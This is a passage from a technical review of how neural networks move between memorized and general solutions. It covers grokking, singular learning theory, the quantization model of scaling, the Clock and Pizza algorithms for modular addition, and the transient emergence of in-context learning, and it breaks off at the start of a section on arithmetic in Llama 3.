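Grokking goes the other way, from a complex solution to a simple one. If both fit the training data equally well, the *nL* terms cancel and the simple solution has the lower free energy from the start. The formula therefore explains why a network would end up with the rule but not why it memorizes first. *n* doesn't measure training time either, since a grokking network trains on the same fixed set of examples throughout. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use the theory only to rank solutions and treat the timing of the switch as a separate problem. They trained networks on addition modulo 53 and averaged the results over 100 runs. Estimated complexity rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed,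 while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate uses only training data, so researchers could use it to detect a hidden change of solution without a test set.

Predicting when one solution will replace another has proved harder. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same task and tested whether the change in free energy predicted how long the switch took. Among the 168 that grokked, the trend was in the expected direction but the fit was poor. A second test on another kind of small network was inconclusive. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) treats the general link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as not yet understood.

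### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, set out to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though some of its abilities appear suddenly. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate facts and skills, called *quanta*, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*-th most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, a model that has learned the first *n* skills has a loss of

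$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *a* is the loss on predictions whose skill the model has learned, *b* is the loss on the others, and ζ(α + 1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The term in *n*<sup>−α</sup> comes from adding up the shares of all the skills still missing. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the number of parameters *N*, and the loss above *a* falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>. If the limit is data and each skill needs a minimum number of examples, the loss falls more slowly, with exponent α/(α + 1).

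Under this model, a larger network extends what a smaller one learned by adding rarer skills. Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss followed a power law. This shows that the proposed process can produce smooth loss curves, but the researchers had built the data to suit it.

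Their evidence from language is weaker. They used Pythia, a public family of language models of different sizes. Across the six smallest models they tested, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 6%. The seventh model did not fit this trend. If the theory is right, skill frequencies should then fall with a slope of about −1.08. To estimate that slope, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions depended on the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, which agrees with the prediction only because the uncertainty is at least 0.2.

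That comparison also can't show that larger models keep the skills of smaller ones, because the groups came from a single model. Most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump, so each would have to depend on several skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it could be "that scaling totally changes what networks learn". A power law in the loss also doesn't show whether larger models keep the smaller models' skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also starts from discrete skills and shows that changing the assumption about how quickly a network learns them changes the exponent.

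*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, when many depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds this dependence to the model. In its version, a skill's demand is how often examples need it, and its difficulty depends on what the network already knows. The network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty. For example, computing *x*<sup>8</sup> is much easier for a network that has learned to square numbers, because it can square three times.

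One experiment used pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" task with one extra step. When child questions were 1.1 times as common as parent questions, networks learned the parent tasks first and appeared to build on them. When child questions were five times as common, networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut. So even when the tasks are the same, the mix of training data can determine whether a new ability extends an old mechanism.

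In both versions of the theory, the list of learned skills can only grow. The list could include both a table of small sums and a general rule for addition, but the theory cannot describe a model switching to the rule for sums it used to look up in the table. Its success in fitting loss curves is therefore not evidence against replacement.

### Data, training time and model size

| Theory | What drives the change | What happens to the earlier solution |
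|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The number of different training examples | It loses strength to a cheaper solution |
| Singular learning theory | The number of samples, with training time as a rough substitute | It gives way to a more accurate and more complex solution |
| Quantization model | Parameters, data or training steps | It stays, and the model adds rarer skills |

Circuit efficiency and singular learning theory seem to disagree about data because the experiments increased different things. Varma and colleagues added new pairs, which favored the rule because a memorizing network had more to store. Carroll and colleagues trained their models for longer on the same list, which favored storing the list because the models got more practice without having more to store. When they lengthened the list, the general method lasted longer, as circuit efficiency would also suggest. A language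 model gets both kinds of data, so one would expect it to store what recurs often and to learn rules for what rarely repeats, such as sums of long numbers.

A larger model can store more answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorized their training data until they reached this capacity. With still larger data sets, they stored less information about particular examples and began to generalize. On this account, the shift depends on the amount of data relative to the size of the model. OLMo3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, could store about 115 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. By one of its checkpoints, it had been trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, or about 39 for every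 bit of capacity, so it could have memorized only a small part of its text.

However, a network with room to memorize doesn't always do so. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. Some had more than enough capacity to store the training set but generalized immediately, and only larger ones memorized first. Song and Ye attribute this to speed. They measured how long each size took to generalize and how long it took to memorize random answers of equal information content. Both times fell as models grew, but memorization sped up more, so above a certain size it finished first.

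Ranking ten tables of different sizes by the model size at which the two times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the model size at which grokking began. However, grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye's fitted curves also implied that no model size would grok in every run once the modulus exceeded about 168. They still found sizes that did at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Where the larger models grokked, their extra size added a period of memorization, but they still reached the general solution.

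Cullen and colleagues report more direct evidence on whether wider networks extend the solutions of smaller ones. Their networks generalized at every width they tried, but the complexity of the final solution grew in proportion to the width. They infer that a wider network doesn't just learn the smaller network's solution and leave the extra neurons unused. The result suggests that wider networks use more neurons, but it doesn't show whether they use a different algorithm. A wide network could spread the same rotation method over more neurons, and its estimated complexity would still rise.

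### Memorization and generalization in language model pretraining

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The closest thing to a report of grokking at this stage is Li and colleagues' study of OLMoE, where texts came to take more similar routes through the model after the loss on them had leveled off. In four subject areas, the average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. But the correlations rest on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Routes converged most in the early layers and grew further apart in the last layer.

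The study's definitions are another reason it is weak evidence that models move from stored answers to rules. Li and colleagues counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stable, even if the model had not yet trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization. They also grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became reliably correct, so part of the late rise in each group's accuracy comes from the grouping.

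Other studies don't find a consistent order. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that by training step 10,000, Pythia could already produce more than 80% of the text sequences it memorized. Its score on a basic grammar test first leveled off at about the same time, so memorization developed alongside this simple kind of generalization or before it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters further into training. Their predictions matched the statistics of short phrases in the training text increasingly closely until the match peaked. It then stayed level or fell slightly, while accuracy on questions that required a long context kept improving. The models seem to have kept phrase matching and added something to it.

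*Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models trained on arithmetic with some deliberately wrong answers learned the general rule before they memorized the exceptions, the reverse of the order in grokking. One training example gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the right answer to nearly all such sums (5485 in this case), although they had never seen those answers in training. They memorized the wrong answers only later. The general mechanism was still present on those examples after memorization, so the models had added the second solution to the first. This order makes sense in terms of circuit efficiency, because the rule could not fit the wrong answers at all and the models had to store them separately.

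*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that models can move in both directions between learned solutions. It examined checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test used prompts whose example labels were swapped, such as positive reviews marked negative. A model that learns from the prompt will swap the next label too, while one that relies on memorized patterns will give the usual label. The models switched back and forth between these behaviors during pretraining. The OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalized better than the one at 4.9 trillion. This decline fits reweighting better than permanent replacement of memorized patterns, since after a permanent replacement the later checkpoint should have done at least as well.

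## Equally accurate networks that use different algorithms

Two networks can use different mechanisms even when they are equally good at a task. So if a strong model adds by rotating angles and a weak one doesn't, the difference may be due to capability or to chance. Researchers have studied this variation most closely in small networks that reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on modular addition and related tasks.

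### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, in which each head computes from the input how much information to take from each position. In others, the researchers fixed all these attention weights at the same value. Networks of both kinds answered every unseen pair correctly. Their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network looks up for each input, usually arranged the inputs around circles, but the two kinds of network differed in the next step.

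The networks with ordinary attention mostly used the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock*. Those with constant attention mostly used another algorithm, the *Pizza*. On a 12-hour clock face, 9 + 5 is 2.

- The Clock adds the two angles. Measured clockwise from the top, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.
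- The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies halfway between the center and 7 o'clock. The midpoint for 12 + 2 lies between the center and 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

With ω = 2π*k*/*p* as before, the midpoint is

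$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b,\ \sin\omega a+\sin\omega b\big)=\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the center, with a minus sign if the midpoint is on the far side. The rest is a direction at half the answer's angle. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Comparing the result with the angle of each possible answer *c* gives the scores:

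$$\text{Clock: }\cos(\omega(a+b-c))\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

The Clock has to multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this because it scales the information from one token by a weight that depends on the tokens. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. Each neuron in these networks passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one, so two neurons that receive the same value with opposite signs add up to its absolute value.

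The extra factor in the Pizza's score makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 10 is opposite 4 and 11 is opposite 5, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center, and the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 2 and 4. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some nearly are. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a Clock network cut down to three circles still scored 100%.

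### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to define two measures. One, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings, and it equals 1 if the responses always match. The Pizza averages the embeddings first, so its gradient symmetricity should be close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the example Pizza network and 0.33 for the example Clock network.

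*Distance irrelevance* is the typical variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by the variation among all pairs. A Pizza network's score depends heavily on *a* − *b*, so pairs with the same difference have similar scores and the ratio is low. The ratio was 0.17 for the example Pizza network and 0.85 for the example Clock network.

The researchers then varied the amount of attention continuously by mixing each head's attention weights with constant ones. Networks tended to use the Pizza when they had little real attention and the Clock when they had more, and the boundary was fairly sharp. Some networks near it may combine the two, using different algorithms for different circles. The boundary also moved with width, as wider networks needed more attention to use the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width adds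 capacity to the other layers, while each attention weight remains a single number. At a width of 1,024, eight times their usual size, they found a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention, though only after several tries.

This effect of width can mislead researchers who compare models of different sizes. A narrow network might use the Clock and a wide one the Pizza, even though both score 100%. A researcher who compared them might wrongly conclude that stronger models add differently, when the two networks differ in size but are equally capable.

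The two algorithms don't account for everything these networks learned. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers, had embeddings that met the researchers' strict test for circles. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a Clock network, but the pattern gradually faded. Small networks may therefore move from one general method to another, as well as from memorized answers to a general method.

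### The same family, different members

Networks can also differ when their design and training data are identical. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks trained to combine two operations into one. In their main example, the operations were the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given any two shuffles, the network had to identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

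They proposed an algorithm based on *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For shuffles, the simplest useful one assigns +1 to any shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another uses 4 × 4 matrices. Writing ρ(*a*) for the matrix of *a*, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by

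$$\text{score}(c)=\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. With the +1/−1 representation, 60 of the 120 shuffles tie for the highest score, so a network needs at least one richer representation as well. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a separate representation.

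Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven tasks of this kind, with four random starts for each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-card task, changing only the random start, the networks learned different representations. Most often a network used the +1/−1 representation and one of the 4 × 4 ones, but some used other representations or more than two. They call this *weak universality*, meaning that the networks' solutions belong to the same family but are not identical. Under *strong universality*, every network would learn the same components.

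Researchers can disagree even about which family of algorithms a network uses. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the five-card experiment with 128 networks and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial +1/−1 case. Instead, they found neurons that tracked *cosets*, which are sets of shuffles such as all those that put a given card in a given position. Combining information from enough of these sets identifies the answer. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. Their account also explained why the networks' loss fell when the researchers replaced each neuron's usual response with an absolute value, which the matrix account did not predict.

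Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two explanations. They found that the networks store sets of vectors that the representation matrices rearrange among themselves, a structure both earlier teams had missed. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For 45% of the five-card networks, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy. The earlier explanations alone gave them no useful guarantee. The disagreement between "matrix multiplication" and "cosets" therefore came largely from two partial descriptions of similar networks. If different teams had studied a weak model and a strong one, a comparison could similarly mistake a difference in their descriptions for a difference between the models.

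### One algorithm or several?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar case against the split between Clock and Pizza. It argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a different set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set.

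If frequencies are chosen at random, the chance that a given wrong answer fits all of them shrinks exponentially as more are added. The number of frequencies a network needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found about that many in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. When they replaced neurons with idealized waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks mostly kept their accuracy.

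However, the unity comes partly from the definition. The researchers acknowledge that any neuron whose response follows a wave satisfies their central theorem, so the theorem can't distinguish between ways of combining the waves. Deeper transformers also needed an extra kind of wave that networks without attention didn't need.

For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs and also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the inputs to the first layer of neurons at a given frequency formed the same flat disc, which is what adding the two embeddings would produce. A design that kept the two embeddings separate produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues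 described it, does not arise naturally.

Their own figures leave room for doubt, because transformers with ordinary and constant attention are close on one measure and clearly different on another. They used a statistical distance between groups of networks, which is larger the more the groups differ. When they compared which inputs activate each neuron most, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either kind and the doughnut design. When they compared gradient symmetricity, it was 0.78, compared with 1.24 to 1.35. However, neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures classifies every network correctly.

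A quite different architecture also learns the same broad method. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, on addition modulo 113. The network represented numbers as angles at six frequencies, and its final state closely matched the cosine and sine of the combined angle at each frequency. Deleting any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Deleting three together reduced it to 87.3%, four to 28.3%, and all six to chance. Other runs used six to eight frequencies.

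Whether two such networks are "the same" depends on the level of description:

| What the researcher compares | Ordinary attention, different random starts | Ordinary and constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Same | Same |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| How the score depends on *a* − *b* | Varies widely | Often different |
| Frequencies used | Usually different | Usually different |

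### Variation between runs as a baseline

A difference between a weak and a strong model is evidence that capability changed the mechanism only if it is larger than the differences among equally strong models. For example, if a weak recurrent network used six frequencies and a strong one used eight, that would be weak evidence of a change, because the number of frequencies varied just as much among Rangamani's equally successful runs.

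Comparing one weak model with one strong model is rarely enough. Suppose 2 out of 10 weak networks use the Pizza algorithm, and 9 out of 10 strong ones do. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 0.5% of the time, so capability clearly matters. But two of the weak networks picked at random would also use different algorithms 36% of the time, so finding the Clock in one weak network and the Pizza in one strong network would be weak evidence. Researchers also have to account for whatever else changed. If the stronger model is wider, they need to compare wide and narrow models that are equally accurate. If it is a later checkpoint of the same network, they need to know how much the mechanism drifts while accuracy stays level.

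The change from memorized answers to rotation passes this test. Nanda and colleagues' networks used different frequencies when trained from different random starts, but they all used the same algorithm. Even the Clock and the Pizza are much more similar to each other than either is to a table of stored answers.

Studies of language models usually lack a baseline for how much circuits vary between random starts. *Position* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they typically don't know whether it would appear under another random start. It cites work by Rivière and Trott, who found that the attention heads most responsible for telling apart a word's meanings were in different layers depending on the random start. Broader features may be more stable. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strikingly similar large-scale structure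 in small language models from different random starts.

Measurement adds more variation. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found that a common method for locating circuits can return substantially different circuits when repeated on the same data. Researchers can estimate this noise by repeating the analysis on one model, but estimating the variation between models requires training several. Trott notes that few developers release the random starts and checkpoints needed for this, and names Pythia and OLMo 2 as model families researchers can use.

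## In-context learning: a new strategy built from the old one's parts

In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to do a task, without changing the network's weights. For example, a network given a few labeled pictures can label a new one by finding the most similar example and copying its label. But if each kind of picture has the same label throughout training, the network could instead memorize the labels. Researchers can therefore train a network on data where both strategies give the right answer and check which one it uses at each stage of training.

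In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight labeled characters and then a ninth to label. To test for in-context learning, the researchers relabeled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each prompt, so the model could get the answer only from the examples. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

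Singh and colleagues call this the opposite of grokking, because a less general solution replaces a more general one. Adding layers had no consistent effect on the fading. Weight decay seemed to prevent it, at least for as long as they trained, which suggests that in-context learning needed smaller weights than memorizing labels did.

### Two strategies in one small network

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP neurons. Each prompt contained two labeled pictures and a third to label, drawn from 12,800 classes with 20 pictures each. One of the two labeled pictures always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept its label throughout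 training.

Four tests revealed which strategy the network was using. Suppose the classes X, Y and Z have the labels 7, 9 and 4 in training, and the third picture is an X:

| Examples in the prompt | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| X labeled 0, Y labeled 1 | 0 requires in-context learning |
| Y labeled 9, Z labeled 4 | 7 requires a memorized label, with no help from the prompt |
| Y labeled 7, Z labeled 4 | 7 requires memory, but the prompt contains the label |
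| X labeled 9, Y labeled 7 | 9 means the network followed the examples, 7 that it followed its memory |

The network almost always failed the second test, even after a much longer run. On the third, it eventually chose correctly between the two labels in the prompt 98.7% of the time. So the later strategy takes the candidate labels from the prompt and uses memory to choose between them.

The fourth test flips the labels to show which strategy dominates when a network has both. This network had both from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. At first, its answers to flipped prompts mostly followed the examples. They then split evenly, and in the end nearly all followed the memorized labels.

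### Swapping layers between checkpoints

In-context learning in this network relied on an *induction head*, a circuit that spanned both layers. First-layer heads copied information about each picture to the position of the label that followed it. Second-layer heads compared the new picture with the information stored at each label position and copied the label whose picture matched best.

In the later strategy, the second layer still matches and copies, but the first-layer heads attend to the label instead of the picture before it. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads turn each label into a typical picture of its class, though they could not verify this directly. If so, the second layer now compares the new picture with a remembered one. In the flipped prompt, the network used to answer 9 because the position of the label 9 held the X from the prompt. Now the position of the label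 7 holds a remembered X, and the network answers 7.

The researchers tested this account by combining layers from different checkpoints of the same run. They first replaced every checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training. Except at the very start of training, these combinations behaved like the original checkpoints. The final second layer could still do its part of in-context learning when paired with an earlier first layer, even though the final network no longer learned in context. They then did the reverse, keeping one checkpoint's first layer and swapping in second layers from later checkpoints. The network still behaved as it had at the original checkpoint, so the change of strategy came from the first layer.

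This transition is both a replacement and an extension, depending on the level of description. The answers stopped depending on the pairings in the prompt, so the old strategy as a whole was gone. But its second layer survived almost unchanged, and the first-layer heads took on a new job. A researcher who relied only on ablation could wrongly conclude that the network had kept its old mechanism, because removing the second-layer heads would break the network both before and after the change. Testing only with flipped labels would suggest that nothing of that mechanism was left.

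### Why in-context learning came first

In-context learning came first, but the later strategy does not seem to depend on it. Singh and colleagues tested this by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, which made in-context learning impossible. The later strategy still developed on nearly the same schedule.

The other strategy helped in-context learning emerge. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made almost no progress for a long time. In-context learning had appeared much sooner on the original data, where it was optional. The network also learned quickly on the reshuffled data if it started with the second layer from a completed ordinary run.

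That second layer came from a network that had once learned in context, so the layer might have kept what in-context learning needs. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on prompts that only the later strategy could solve, and transplanted its second layer at different stages of training. Layers saved between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences allowed in-context learning to form, but earlier and later ones did not. A partly formed version of the later strategy therefore supplies a part that in-context learning needs. Once complete, that strategy prevented in-context learning from appearing, even when the researchers switched the network to the original data.

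In-context learning can overtake the strategy that helps it because the part it still has to learn is simpler. Copying the previous picture is a single rule that works for every class, while the later strategy has to learn 12,800 pairings. In-context learning never appeared with only 1,600 classes and five pictures of each, probably because the network could learn the smaller set of pairings too quickly.

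Singh and colleagues reduced the interaction to a small model in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, toward target values marked with stars:

$$\text{loss}=\big(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

The products are tensor products, which multiply every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. In-context learning needs *a*, *b* and *c*, while the later strategy needs *d* instead of *a*. The strategies share *b* and *c*, but they compete because the last term penalizes having both *a* and *d*. The researchers made *d* eight times as long as the other vectors, which slows its learning. If μ is above zero, only the later strategy can bring the loss to zero, so *a* grows first and then shrinks away as *d* forms. If μ is zero, *a* grows first and stays.

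The constant μ stands for whatever makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run. In the real task, the likely cause was that the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers made the matching example identical to the picture to be labeled, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer design from 2023, though that result is less conclusive because in-context learning had only partly faded in the comparison run.

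### Predicting which strategy dominates

Other researchers have tried to predict the outcome from the amount of training and the diversity of the data. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *Markov chains*, which are tables of how likely each symbol is to come after any given symbol. A network could estimate the table from the sequence so far, which works for any chain, or identify which memorized chain had produced the sequence. Either method could use counts of single symbols or of neighboring pairs, which makes four strategies. A weighted average of the four matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly.

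The networks relied on stored chains when trained on few chains and estimated the table when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, they could learn to estimate the table from pairs and then slowly return to stored chains, which gave better predictions in training. The weights that Park and colleagues fitted on training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derived a formula for the balance between one memorizing and one general strategy:

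$$\text{memorizing share}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

*N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing strategy's training loss is, and Δ*C* is the penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. As in singular learning theory, complexity matters most at first and accuracy later. The two strategies have equal shares when η reaches zero, at

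$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the time to the switch. More varied data makes memorizing more complex and less useful, so this time grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. With enough tasks, the switch may not happen during a practical training run. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants, then compared each strategy's predicted share with how closely the networks' outputs resembled that strategy. They found correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across three kinds of task.

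Because the formula uses only outputs, it can't show whether the strategies share parts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits for the Markov chain task and found that both strategies based on pairs use the first layer to look up the previous symbol. To estimate the table, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them. To identify a stored chain, it averages information over the whole sequence. The first layer keeps its role and the second changes, the reverse of what happened with the labeled pictures, so which layer keeps its role apparently depends on the task.

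Gibson and colleagues also found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94, memorization started first and the network never learned to estimate the table from pairs. When they made the estimation circuit slower to learn, this threshold roughly doubled, as expected if the outcome depends on which strategy starts first. Above an estimated 7,000, the network apparently could not store the chains well enough for memorization to take over. Between the thresholds, the general strategy appeared and eventually faded.

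The effect of model size is less clear. Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it estimated the table from pairs, and Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorization in wider networks. But Singh and colleagues found in their 2023 experiments that in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. They suggest that the extra width reduced competition for space inside the network.

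### Can fading happen without competing circuits?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in one well-studied task the fading is further progress toward a single solution. In this task, which Carroll and colleagues also used, a model predicts results from a hidden formula drawn from a fixed list. Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is approximately the memorizing solution without its more complicated terms. A model first learns the average formula, then a term that estimates the current formula from the examples. It then learns further terms that pull this estimate toward formulas on the list, which makes the estimate worse for new formulas.

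They obtained the same rise and fall in models whose internal features stay fixed during training, so these models could not build competing circuits. Their theory also predicts that memorization depends on how far the listed formulas depart from a bell-curve distribution. They tested this in 12-layer transformers with 256 formulas. When they removed the main departure, the network kept generalizing for the whole run, and when they reduced it to 30% of its usual size, memorization was delayed. The number of formulas was the same each time, so that number alone doesn't determine whether or when the network memorizes.

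On this account, the later solution extends the earlier one, even though the model gets worse at new formulas. But the theory covers only this task, and it describes the function a model computes, not the parts that compute it. In the picture-labeling network, first-layer heads stopped copying the neighboring picture, so the old strategy lost a part.

### From small transformers to language models

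Most of this evidence comes from tiny networks trained on artificial data, and it mainly compares earlier and later checkpoints, not smaller and larger models. The later networks were stronger only at their training task, and they had become worse at using new labels. Singh and colleagues found that rare items can delay the fading. Language contains many rare items, so the fading may take much longer to appear in language models, if it appears at all.

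*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports the closest parallel in language models. It compares induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact description of the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the more complex function vector mechanism to form, but the change doesn't by itself show that the function vector mechanism depended on induction.

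Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters divide the work in a similar way to the small picture-labeling network. When the models are given sentences with invented labels, heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label. Heads in the upper layers match the new sentence's class against those entries and copy the corresponding label. So a language model could in principle change strategy as the small network did, by changing what the middle layers write while the upper layers go on matching and copying.

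## How language models add and subtract in a single pass

Unlike the small networks trained only on modular addition, language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and they can answer 226 − 68 in a single pass. The Llama 3 models are convenient for studying this because they treat every whole number up to 999 as one token, so they have to produce 158 all at once instead of digit by digit. In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed four accounts of how models do this: many simple heuristics, rotation around circles, parallel estimates of the sum's size and last digit, and a separate circuit for each digit. Later experiments on Llama 3.1 suggest that these accounts largely describe the same neurons.

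### Heuristic neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. They used activation patching to find the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, 226 − 68 goes through these steps:

1. In the first layer, MLP neurons add numerical information to each number. One fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68.
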